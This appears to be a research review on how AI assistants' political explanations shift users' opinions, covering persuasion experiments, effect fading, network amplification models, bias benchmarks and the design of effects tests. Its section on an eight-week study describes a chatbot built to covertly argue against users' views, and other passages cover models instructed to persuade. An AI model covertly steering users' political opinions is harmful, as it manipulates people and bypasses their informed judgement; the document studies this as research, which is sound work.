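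These studies suggest that users would mind a refusal less if an assistant explained the debate on assisted dying and declined only to give its own opinion. However, the studies were not about political balance, and they measured people's reactions to the reply rather than their views on the subject. A refusal contains no arguments, so it should have little direct influence on opinion, but it may have an indirect influence if the user turns to a more slanted source.

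Lectures are closer to what reactance researchers have studied. Suppose a user asks for the arguments in favour of assisted dying and the assistant begins by telling her that she "must remember the value of every human life". The wording is controlling and hints at a view. Reactance theory predicts that she will be irritated and may come to favour legalisation more. Rosenberg and colleagues describe research in which a controlling message provoked the most reactance among people who had felt safe and certain beforehand, so users with settled views may react most strongly against a lecture.

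*Don't touch that dial* reports an experiment with about 500 people on smart thermostats that change a home's temperature settings. The wording of the thermostat's messages affected how much people felt that the device threatened their freedom. Changes without a clear justification also provoked slightly more anger on average than changes with one (1.77 against 1.49). A lecture from an AI assistant may have a weaker effect, because it only comments on a person's decision, while the thermostat makes the decision for them. An assistant that needs to add a caution could still give its reason and avoid words like "must", for instance by saying that some disabled people oppose legalising assisted dying because they fear pressure to die.

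## How large and lasting the shifts are outside the laboratory

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to read or chat and asked for their opinions minutes later. Outside an experiment, people decide whether to ask an assistant about politics, and months may pass before they vote. The largest effects AI has had in experiments give a rough upper limit on how much a balanced explanation could shift opinions. Evidence on how these effects fade and how people use assistants in everyday life suggests that the real shifts are far smaller.

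### Models told to persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures, which come from a contest between AI models and skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated the statement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political instead.

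The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the policies and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with a non-political chat (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
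| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The AI models lost their advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, which suggests that the advantage came mainly from supplying more information. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chat with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

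*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments, with 19,145 people and seven models, that compared AI chats with campaign advertisements. Chats in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition raised support by 20.3 percentage points, while a 30- to 60-second video advertisement raised it by 13.5. Chats against a $15 minimum wage raised opposition by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. The 5.9-point figure is less reliable because a technical fault left the advertisement blank, so the researchers used an adjusted result from an earlier study.

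These percentages count people who switched between supporting and not supporting a policy, so they are not comparable with the points in the table. People also spent much more time with the chatbots than they would with an advertisement. The chatbots wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation, and an advertisement might be as persuasive per minute.

In both studies, the models had instructions to persuade, and they almost always complied. Chen, Kalla and Le mention one conversation in which Claude declined and discussed both sides instead. They also found that people's views shifted less in conversations where the model hedged or acknowledged trade-offs, as a balanced explanation normally does. This is only an association, since a model may hedge more when people resist its arguments.

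*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models instructed to argue a side with models given no such instruction. Only the instructed models detectably moved people towards their side. For the others, the plausible range excluded even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. However, Frantzi and colleagues and Potter and colleagues found shifts of roughly 1.5 to 4 points on a 100-point scale without an instruction to persuade. Together, these results put the immediate effect of an assistant with no side to argue between zero and a third of the effect of an AI trying hard to persuade.

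### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people rated the same policies a second time. Among these people, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When people made a new decision about donating, about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

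The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, and about a third of the original participants did not take part. But people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, so dropouts probably don't explain why the AI's effect lasted better.

An earlier follow-up suggests that most of the fading happens early. In the 2025 experiments with 19 models, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If opinions kept fading at that rate, with about 40% surviving each month, almost nothing would remain after ten months:

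0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

The later study found that about 15% of the shift remained. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but the results fit a pattern in which most of a shift disappears within weeks and a small part lasts.

Changes in beliefs about facts may last longer. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's original 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories, the reduction in belief was as large after two months as at first. Perhaps this is because people hear new arguments about immigration every week but seldom hear new ones about the moon landings.

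Nobody has run a follow-up this long after a balanced explanation. Frantzi and colleagues found a shift of 3.7 points on a 100-point scale after non-directive conversations about feminism. If that shift faded as much as the AI persuaders' effect did, about half a point would remain. Even a temporary shift can affect a vote, though. If a voter reads about assisted dying the night before a referendum on it, any shift in her opinion has little time to fade before she votes.

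### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

Ordinary use differs from all these experiments in that political subjects come up among recipes, emails and homework. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closest to reproducing it. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks:

- The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally.
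- The second group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimated the effects on a question with two possible answers at 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

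The result is reassuring about unintended influence on subjects that users rarely raise. If a chatbot meant to change people's minds had so little effect in two months, an assistant without that aim should usually have less. The result also suggests that exposure matters more than persuasive skill, since people in the third group had to discuss the policy and people in the first did not.

The average of 0.034 includes everyone in the first group, however often they raised the topic. If only one in ten ever raised it, and the chatbot had no effect on the rest, the effect among those who did would be 0.34 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.1), nearly as large as that of the open conversation. The result might therefore be different for a subject that users ask about constantly, such as a coming election. If the three groups were about equal in size, the estimate's margin of error is also probably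 about as large as the estimate itself.

The experiment did not measure the influence of an ordinary chatbot's answers, which matters most for balanced explanations. It compared a covertly persuasive chatbot with an ordinary one, so it measured only what the covert persuasion added. If the ordinary chatbot's default answers and the covert version's other answers both moved users 3 points towards higher taxes, subtracting one group's average from the other's would remove those 3 points. To detect them, the researchers would have needed a group that used no chatbot, or one that used a chatbot unable to discuss the policy.

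The covert chatbot also pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. This was a sensible test of whether people can resist hidden persuasion, but a latent bias would push both groups the same way. The experiment covered only one economic policy, and opinions on it may be easier or harder to change than opinions on a moral question like assisted dying.

### Small shifts among many people

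A shift too small for any user to notice could still matter if it affected many people and usually went the same way. Suppose that a country has 150 million voters, that 10% of them discuss an issue with an assistant, and that 1 in 100 of those changes sides:

150,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 150,000 people

The 1 in 100 has to be a net figure, after subtracting people who change sides in the other direction. If users of one assistant moved left and users of another moved right, the net change could be close to zero. But the six models in *DeliberationBench* had similar effects, which suggests that switching between assistants would not reliably cancel a shift.

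In this example, 150,000 people are 0.1% of voters. In a referendum, each would move one vote from one side to the other, so the winning margin would change by 0.2 percentage points. That is enough to decide only the closest contests. For comparison, Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 0.24 points. In an election between parties, the effect would be smaller, because most people who change their minds about one policy still vote for the same party.

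A UK survey of 2,499 people helps to check whether the 10% is realistic. Luettgau and colleagues, whose experiments compared chatbots with web search, found that as many as 13% of eligible voters, and 32% of chatbot users, had used a chatbot to look for political information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. The figure is probably higher now, since far more people use chatbots. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues estimate that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. Politics is only a small part of what they discuss, judging by Anthropic's figures for Claude.

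However, these figures cover political information of any kind, while the example requires 10% of voters to discuss the same issue. That might happen with a presidential race or a national referendum. If only 1% asked about a less prominent question, the result would be 15,000 people instead of 150,000.

The 1 in 100 figure is harder to judge. It matches the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion, but that effect was averaged over a group that included people who may never have discussed the policy. The figure also depends on what chatbots are compared with. Chatbots and search engines seem to move attitudes by similar amounts, so many of the 150,000 might have changed their minds anyway after looking the issue up online.

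### Whether exposure, fading and competition cancel the effect

Sceptics expect persuasive AI to have much less influence in practice than in experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. The psychologist David Rand, whose own experiments show that chatbots can persuade, similarly says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that a chatbot can only persuade people who engage with it.

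*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. According to Simon, the paper estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. The difference is smaller than AI's low running costs would suggest.

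The US midterm elections of November 2026 gave limited evidence of how many voters engage with AI messages. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign that used AI to text voters, of whom 1.7% replied. Between 10 and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters texted, that would be 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 conversations that long.

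Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is good evidence against a huge effect in the Republicans' favour, but it can't rule out a small one. Polls miss by several points for many reasons, and the shift in the example above would change the margin by only 0.2 points. The advertising also consisted of finished messages, so it is weak evidence about the effect of conversations.

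The argument about attention applies much better to campaigns than to assistants. A campaign has to interrupt people, but someone who asks an assistant to explain assisted dying has already decided to pay attention. Research on reactance suggests she also has little reason to resist the answer. The limit on an assistant's influence is how often people ask. Those who ask may also differ from those who don't. If they are mostly undecided, the assistant reaches the people whose views are easiest to shift, but if they mostly follow politics closely, they will already know many of the arguments.

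Fading is a stronger objection. If about 15% of the effect remained by election day, the 150,000 people in the example would become roughly 22,000. Repeated use could offset some of this. Suppose someone discusses the same issue once a month, each conversation has the full effect, and 40% of any shift survives to the next month. The total would level off at

1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7

times the effect of one conversation. Even this is probably too high, because a second explanation repeats most of the first and leaves less to learn. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

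After an assistant shifts people's opinions, friends, newspapers and campaigns give them reasons to change their minds back, and these influences often have larger effects than the assistant's. But campaigns on opposite sides partly cancel each other out, so a small influence that always pushes in the same direction could change the result even when other influences are much larger.

### When small biases spread through a network

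The calculations so far treat each user separately, but people also influence one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied what might happen when AI models rewrite the messages people send each other. They asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original meaning. The models still changed how favourable the posts were to the topic, and models from different companies often shifted them in the same direction. For example, Google's Gemma 3 made the posts it improved more favourable on every topic tested except atheism.

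The researchers then put such a bias into a mathematical model of a social network. It builds on earlier work by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, which has some support from experiments. People start with an opinion and keep revising it after seeing other people's posts:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they see

Here λ is stubbornness, the weight that people give to their original opinion. The AI changes each post before anyone else reads it:

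opinion in the post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

The number m is the weight that the edited post gives to the writer's opinion, and ν is the position towards which the AI pulls every post.

Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour), and an AI assistant edits their posts. Each edited post gives 95% weight to the writer's opinion and 5% to the AI's position, which is 90. The first posts then come out at 52, a shift of 2 points. If readers give 10% weight to their starting opinion and 90% to the posts they read, they move to 51.8 and their next posts come out at 53.7. Over repeated rounds, opinion settles at about 62, a shift about six times as large as the effect of one edit. The size of this final shift depends heavily on how much weight people give their starting opinions.

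| Stubbornness (λ) | Final average opinion | Final shift divided by the effect of one edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62.4 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 51.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 50.5 | 0.25 |

In this simplified version, the network amplifies the bias only if λ is below about 0.49, meaning that people give slightly more weight to other people's posts than to their own original view. Otherwise it weakens the bias. The Catalan newspaper Ara reports that the researchers also simulated a network of 80,000 X users, 60% of whom used AI to write, and found a long-run shift 9.2 times as large as the bias in a single text. A ratio that high would require λ to be below 0.1 in the simplified version, which may be realistic for opinions about a new gadget but probably isn't for opinions about abortion.

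Other assumptions in the model also favour amplification. The AI pulls posts towards the same point indefinitely, and writers accept its edits. Readers always move towards the opinions they see, so nobody reacts against a post or stops following its author. No news arrives from outside the network. Tsirtsis and colleagues used LinkedIn's tool for improving posts as a leading example, but LinkedIn has since discontinued it.

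A balanced explanation works differently because it may change what a user thinks without rewriting everything she later tells her friends. In the researchers' model, this is like changing her original opinion once. If an answer moved everyone's original opinion by 2 points and the AI then left their posts alone, the network would spread the shift without enlarging it, and the final average would also move by 2 points.

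Repeated influence is more plausible when a platform attaches explanations to posts. On X, users can select "Explain this post" to have Grok provide context. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran Grok on posts about abortion, following X's published code, and found that its context agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice ones. They traced the difference to one guideline in X's instructions. A single sentence in a prompt could therefore slant the explanations that many people read while following the same debate, though the study did not measure readers' opinions.

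## How to measure and reduce an assistant's net influence

Researchers have to test an assistant's answers separately from their effects on users' opinions, because slanted answers don't always change opinions and fair ones can. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested Grok's answers but not their effects, and developers also mostly publish tests of answers. Such tests are much cheaper than tests of effects, because one AI model can grade thousands of answers from another.

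### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses pairs of opposing requests. On assisted dying, one prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of legalisation and the other for an essay against it. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers each prompt in a separate conversation.
2. Another model, the grader, compares the two answers. The pair counts as even-handed if both answers are helpful and have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
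3. The grader also records whether the answers acknowledge the opposing view and whether the model refused either request.
4. Anthropic averages the results over all the pairs, giving each pair the same weight.

The 2025 version had 1,350 prompt pairs on 150 topics, mainly from US politics, and covered stories and jokes as well as essays and analysis. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers.

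Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the grader, so it also graded its own answers. As a check, Anthropic had other models grade some of the pairs. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of them, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But two models would also agree if they made the same mistake about what sounds neutral. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked.

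Scores have since risen almost to the maximum. Anthropic reported 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). This automated news site found no pair count, grader or margin of error for the result. It then ran its own test with a different design, in which a judge from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. Even a perfect 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%, so a test this small can't confirm the 99%. Also, when nearly every pair passes, the test can't show much difference between models.

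### OpenAI's five signs of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions that vary in slant, five on each of 100 topics. For each topic, one question is neutral, two lean mildly left or right, and two are emotionally charged, such as a question that begins by declaring that the country is "being invaded". A good model should keep its facts and its coverage of the issue the same whatever the tone of the question.

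A grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five signs of bias in each answer:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to discuss a political question without a valid reason

The grader then gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI's older models scored at worst 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was rare on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard did not score zero.

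OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed signs of political bias, but most of the sampled answers had nothing to do with politics. If about 5.75% of ChatGPT conversations were political, as on Claude, the rate among political answers could be as high as 0.17%, or 1 in 575. That is still low, but the grader counts only the kinds of bias that OpenAI defined.

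The test also leaves out answers that use web search, which matter a lot during elections. When Anthropic tested Claude on questions about the 2026 midterms, Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. OpenAI's results are also a year old, and the company has since replaced the models it tested with GPT-6.

### Approval from both sides

Both developers rely on AI graders, whereas Stray and colleagues asked people. Their study, PARETO, tests their definition of neutrality as maximum equal approval. This is the point on the Pareto frontier where the gap between the two sides' approval scores, |s₁ − s₂|, is smallest.

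The study used 200 questions from Reddit posts, ten for each of 20 issues, and kept the posters' often heated wording. Five models gave their default answers to each question. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer that had a short paragraph on each side and a closing sentence on trade-offs. Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

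| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On average, every default except Grok's was more popular with liberals, but on school vouchers and hate speech, most of the defaults were more popular with conservatives.

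Grok's result shows why the definition includes the Pareto frontier. Its two scores differ by only 0.01, but its default answer was on the frontier for just one of the 20 issues. On each of the other 19, another answer did better with one side and no worse with the other. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 issues and was the neutral one on 12.

Participants approved of balanced answers slightly less than answers that argued their own side. Approval fell from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals, or about 8% in each group. Ratings of fairness fell by no more than 2%. Approval fell much more on some issues, with drops reaching 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to hearing from the other side at all. One participant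 wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

### Forced choices and open questions

Many earlier studies gave models political quizzes in which they had to agree or disagree with statements, and usually found that the models leaned left. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, argues that the format may have produced some of that lean. A model that has to agree or disagree with "The government should regulate corporations more" cannot reply that there are good arguments on both sides. Its forced answers may match liberal positions even if it would give a balanced account when allowed to.

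Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The base version was trained only to predict text, while the other was trained further to act as an assistant. The base version continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", but it predicted that Medicare for All, a public health insurance scheme, would be a disaster. The assistant version gave neutral answers to all 84 prompts. On abortion, it called the subject complex and listed arguments for and against.

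Tam also used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern in the assistant version's internal activity that distinguished Republican from Democratic text. Scores based on this pattern spanned 1.75 in the base version but only 0.40 in the assistant. Nearly all of the assistant's scores were slightly on the Republican side, although its writing was neutral. A model can therefore appear to have three different political leanings, depending on whether it is judged by a quiz, its internal activity or an ordinary answer.

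Ordinary answers are the best guide to what users will read, since few users give an assistant a quiz. But the quiz format can't account for the whole liberal lean. Stray and colleagues also used open questions, and four of the five defaults still pleased liberals more. An answer can list arguments for both sides, as Llama's did, and still give one side better arguments. Tam's evidence also comes from a single small model, and she warns that its neutrality may be fragile. The partisan pattern remains inside the model, and partisan answers could return if it infers a user's party and tailors its answers to it. Developers should therefore also run their tests with a user's political history in the conversation.

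### Why a good score does not mean no effect

An answer could pass all of these tests and still shift readers' opinions. In the worked example with Bayes' rule, average confidence fell even though the two arguments were equally strong. A grader could not detect this problem by comparing the arguments. It would need information about what readers had already heard to predict the shift.

Anthropic's test also mainly checks whether partisans of both sides get equally good help, because many of its prompts ask for a persuasive essay or an argument for one side. Equally good essays for and against assisted dying don't show which facts the model would include if a user asked it to explain the subject. The test covers only the first reply, so it would miss a model that yields to the user as a conversation goes on.

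Users' approval of a conversation is also a poor measure of how much it influenced them. In the experiment on feminism, people found sycophantic conversations more persuasive, but these conversations did not shift their opinions detectably more than others did.

A poor score for even-handedness doesn't prove that a model has more influence. *DeliberationBench* found very similar effects on opinion across six models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and a version of Llama 4. Anthropic's even-handedness scores for those three range from 66% for Llama 4 to 96% for Grok 4. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different versions of Llama 4 and *DeliberationBench* could have missed moderate differences between models. Still, there is no evidence yet that models whose answers score higher shift users' opinions less.

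### A test of effects

To measure net influence, researchers need an experiment with people:

1. Before recruiting anyone, they publish the questions, the comparison condition and the smallest shift that would matter.
2. Participants rate their attitude to the policy, their certainty and the factual beliefs behind their view.
3. The researchers randomly assign them to the assistant or to the comparison condition.
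4. Everyone answers the same questions again straight afterwards.
5. Both groups answer once more after a month or longer.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, apart from what they read. The researchers subtract the comparison group's average change from the assistant group's to get the net influence. In the experiment on feminism, about two-fifths of the apparent shift after a non-directive conversation would have happened without the model.

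Answering a survey first may make people stick to what they said. To check for this, researchers can let a random part of each group skip the first survey and see whether they end up with different views from the rest.

The researchers should publish each group's standard deviation as well as its average. If the spread widened, separate results for people who began on each side show whether this happened because the two camps moved apart.

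### How many people it takes

The number of people needed depends on the size of the shift. For a standard comparison of two averages, the number in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, so it would detect a true effect of size d four times out of five. Because d is squared, an effect half as large takes four times as many people to detect.

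The first survey lets researchers reduce n by multiplying it by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between people's answers before and after. The last column assumes r = 0.8.

| Effect size d | Experiment with an effect of this size | People per group | With a first survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | One openly persuasive conversation | 120 | 44 |
| 0.14 | A non-directive conversation about feminism | 800 | 290 |
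| 0.034 | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 13,600 | 4,900 |

These figures are for one model and one question. *DeliberationBench* had about 43 people for each combination of model and topic, enough to detect a difference of about d = 0.36 between two models if the correlation was 0.8. It would usually have missed a difference of 0.14.

A lasting effect is harder to detect. If 15% of a shift of d = 0.14 remained after several months, d would be 0.021, and a follow-up without a baseline survey would need about 35,600 people per group. A follow-up of realistic size can rule out a large lasting effect but not a small one. Changes in the spread of opinions also take large samples to detect. A 5% rise in the standard deviation would require roughly 3,300 people per group if opinions follow a normal distribution.

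To show that an assistant has almost no influence, a developer needs an experiment in which the plausible range for the effect falls entirely within limits set in advance. Finding no effect in a small experiment isn't enough. With limits of ±0.1 standard deviations and a true effect of zero, the experiment needs about 1,700 people per group.

### How the comparison can reverse the verdict

Suppose that average support for legal assisted dying is 60 out of 100 among people who chat about holidays, 63 among people who ask the assistant about assisted dying and 66 among people who read an encyclopedia article on it. The assistant moves opinion 3 points towards legalisation compared with the holiday chat, but 3 points away from it compared with the encyclopedia article. Two accurate reports of the same experiment could therefore find opposite biases because they used different comparison groups.

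Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison condition | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A chat about something else | The total effect of asking the assistant | Treats everything people learn as influence |
| A web search | The effect of using an assistant instead of a search engine | Search results may have the same slant |
| An encyclopedia article | The effect of replacing a fixed, edited text | The article may not be neutral |
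| The previous version of the assistant | The effect of an update | Cannot reveal a slant common to both versions |

Luettgau and colleagues found that opinions shifted in a progressive direction compared with an unrelated chat, where users did no research, but hardly at all compared with a web search. A developer who wanted to look neutral would therefore choose web search as the comparison, and a critic would choose the unrelated chat.

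The best solution is to use at least two comparison groups and publish both results. Comparing the assistant's users with people who had an unrelated chat measures the total effect, and comparing them with people who used a good alternative source shows how much of that effect is specific to the assistant. Neither comparison can show which opinion people ought to hold after learning the facts.

### Why chat logs are not enough

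Developers can use their records of millions of conversations to find out what people ask. On Election Day 2026, about 10% of US conversations in the Claude app touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The share about elections or voting was up about tenfold from 0.51% in an earlier one-week sample. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote when the contest was a judicial race or ballot measure. Voters also tend to know little about these contests, so these contests would be good subjects for an effects test.

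The logs can't show how the answers affected anyone's opinion. Few users state their view both before and after an answer, and a user who writes "good point" may only be polite. People who ask about assisted dying also differ from people who don't. If users who discussed it in October sound more favourable in December, a court case or a death in the family could have prompted both the question and the change of mind. The logs don't record what the same people would have thought without the assistant.

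A developer could solve part of this by randomly giving users different versions of an answer. But it would see later opinions only from those who returned to the subject, and one version might make people more likely to return. It would also have to infer their opinions from what they wrote.

### What tracking would cost in privacy

To track users' opinions properly, a company would have to keep a record of what each user thinks about abortion, immigration or God, and update it over months. European Union law gives special protection to data about political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs, which companies may process only on limited grounds such as explicit consent. A leak could reveal users' views to their employers or governments. Users who knew about the record might also stop asking about sensitive subjects.

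The file would be valuable to anyone who wanted to influence the people in it, including the company that kept it. If the assistant could read the file, monitoring its influence could increase that influence, because it might begin to tailor its answers to each user's politics. Tam thinks that cues like a user's politics could bring back partisan answers.

Paid volunteers avoid most of these problems. They can consent, use separate accounts and have their records deleted at the end. A few thousand are enough for an effects test. They may not behave like ordinary users, but inviting a random sample of users to take part would reduce that difference.

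Researchers can also hide individual opinions by adding randomness to the answers. Each person privately flips a coin, answers a yes-or-no question truthfully on heads, and gives a random answer on tails. Nobody can be sure what any one person thinks, but researchers can still estimate the average. The random answers halve the measured difference between two groups, so the experiment needs about four times as many people.

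### Changing how assistants write answers

Warnings and disclosure affect how people receive an answer, and penalties in training would change the model. A developer can also change how the assistant presents an explanation. Several such changes are easy to make, but most of the evidence for them is about the answers or users' approval, and hardly any is about users' opinions.

The simplest change is to have the assistant choose at random which side to present first. The case for legalisation then comes first in half the answers and the case against in the other half, so the average effect of order disappears if both sides gain equally from coming first. They may not, since critical summaries in the shopping experiment gained much more from coming first than favourable ones did. Each reader also still sees only one order, so individual opinions may still move. Nobody has tested random order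 in an assistant's explanations, but it takes no extra effort and leaves out no information.

Giving each side one short paragraph has better support. In PARETO, the gap in approval between liberals and conservatives was 0.12 for GPT's default answers and 0.01 for its balanced answers. The same model wrote both, so the difference comes from the instructions. Conservative approval rose by 0.08 and liberal approval fell by 0.03. However, Stray and colleagues did not measure whether the balanced answers changed opinions less. Participants also criticised the balanced answers more often than the defaults for being unclear and for treating a one-sided question as if it had two sides.

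An assistant could ask for the user's own reasons before explaining anything. A user who has written down her view can then compare it with what she thinks afterwards. But asking might also make the answer more influential, because the assistant could address exactly what the user believes, as the single tailored message about conspiracy theories did. Nor does stating a view first prevent it from changing, since the people who only recorded their opinions about feminism still moved a little. Asking should be optional, because it also collects opinions that a privacy-conscious developer would rather not have.

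Separating facts from value judgements would make it easier for users to understand why they changed their minds. On assisted dying, the assistant could first describe Oregon's safeguards and Canada's wider eligibility, giving each claim the weight that the evidence supports. It could then say that people who accept all these facts still disagree about whether anyone may deliberately end a life. This probably wouldn't reduce the shift caused by learning about the safeguards, but it would let a reader see that a fact had changed her mind and check that fact. The section on values needs care, because some participants in PARETO found answers that applied cost-benefit analysis to a moral problem dehumanising.

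All of these changes depend on the model's instructions, which strongly affect its answers. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that simple changes to the instructions could easily control the slant that models added to people's posts. Anthropic reports that the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, can substantially change Claude's answers. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, which makes its ranking of the models less certain.

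Instructions are just as easy to change for the worse. A company that builds its own product on a model can replace them, and a score from the developer's app may then no longer apply. Developers and these companies therefore need to repeat the tests of answers whenever they edit the instructions, and to run a new effects test when an edit changes which facts or arguments most users see.

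## Whether an assistant should limit its influence on users' values

Suppose a developer tests how its assistant's explanation of assisted dying affects users' opinions. The explanation is accurate, and people on both sides rate it as fair, but it raises average support for legalisation by 2 points on a 100-point scale compared with an unrelated chat. The developer has to decide whether to do anything about this shift.

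The 2 points measure an attitude, so users' values may not have changed. To check, the developer could ask users how much weight they give to personal choice and to the protection of life. If those answers stay the same, a limit on influencing values would not apply here, though a limit on influencing opinions would.

When a balanced answer shifts users' opinions, the developer has four main options. It could judge the answer only by its content, or edit it until it no longer shifts average opinion. It could also accept the shift if a fair process would also produce it, or if users would endorse it once they understood how it happened.

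### Judging only the content

A developer that judged only content would check the answer again for errors, omissions and loaded wording, and then leave it alone. On this view, people may change their minds when they learn true things, and the developer should not prevent it.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) support part of this view in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, which distinguishes harm from the process of persuasion from harm from its outcome. Manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information, so it damages people's autonomy even when the outcome is good. Rational persuasion doesn't damage autonomy, because it relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, but its outcome can still be harmful. For example, a parent might accept good advice about a nutritious meal without knowing that their child is allergic to one of the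 ingredients.

Several philosophers cited by El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence in a similar way. Daniel Susser and his co-authors define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Robert Noggle describes the common view that manipulation is wrong in itself, although other considerations can outweigh the wrong. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby reports that medical ethicists have usually considered rational persuasion always permissible because it respects people's capacity to reason. Under these accounts, influence is not wrong merely because it moves many people in the same direction.

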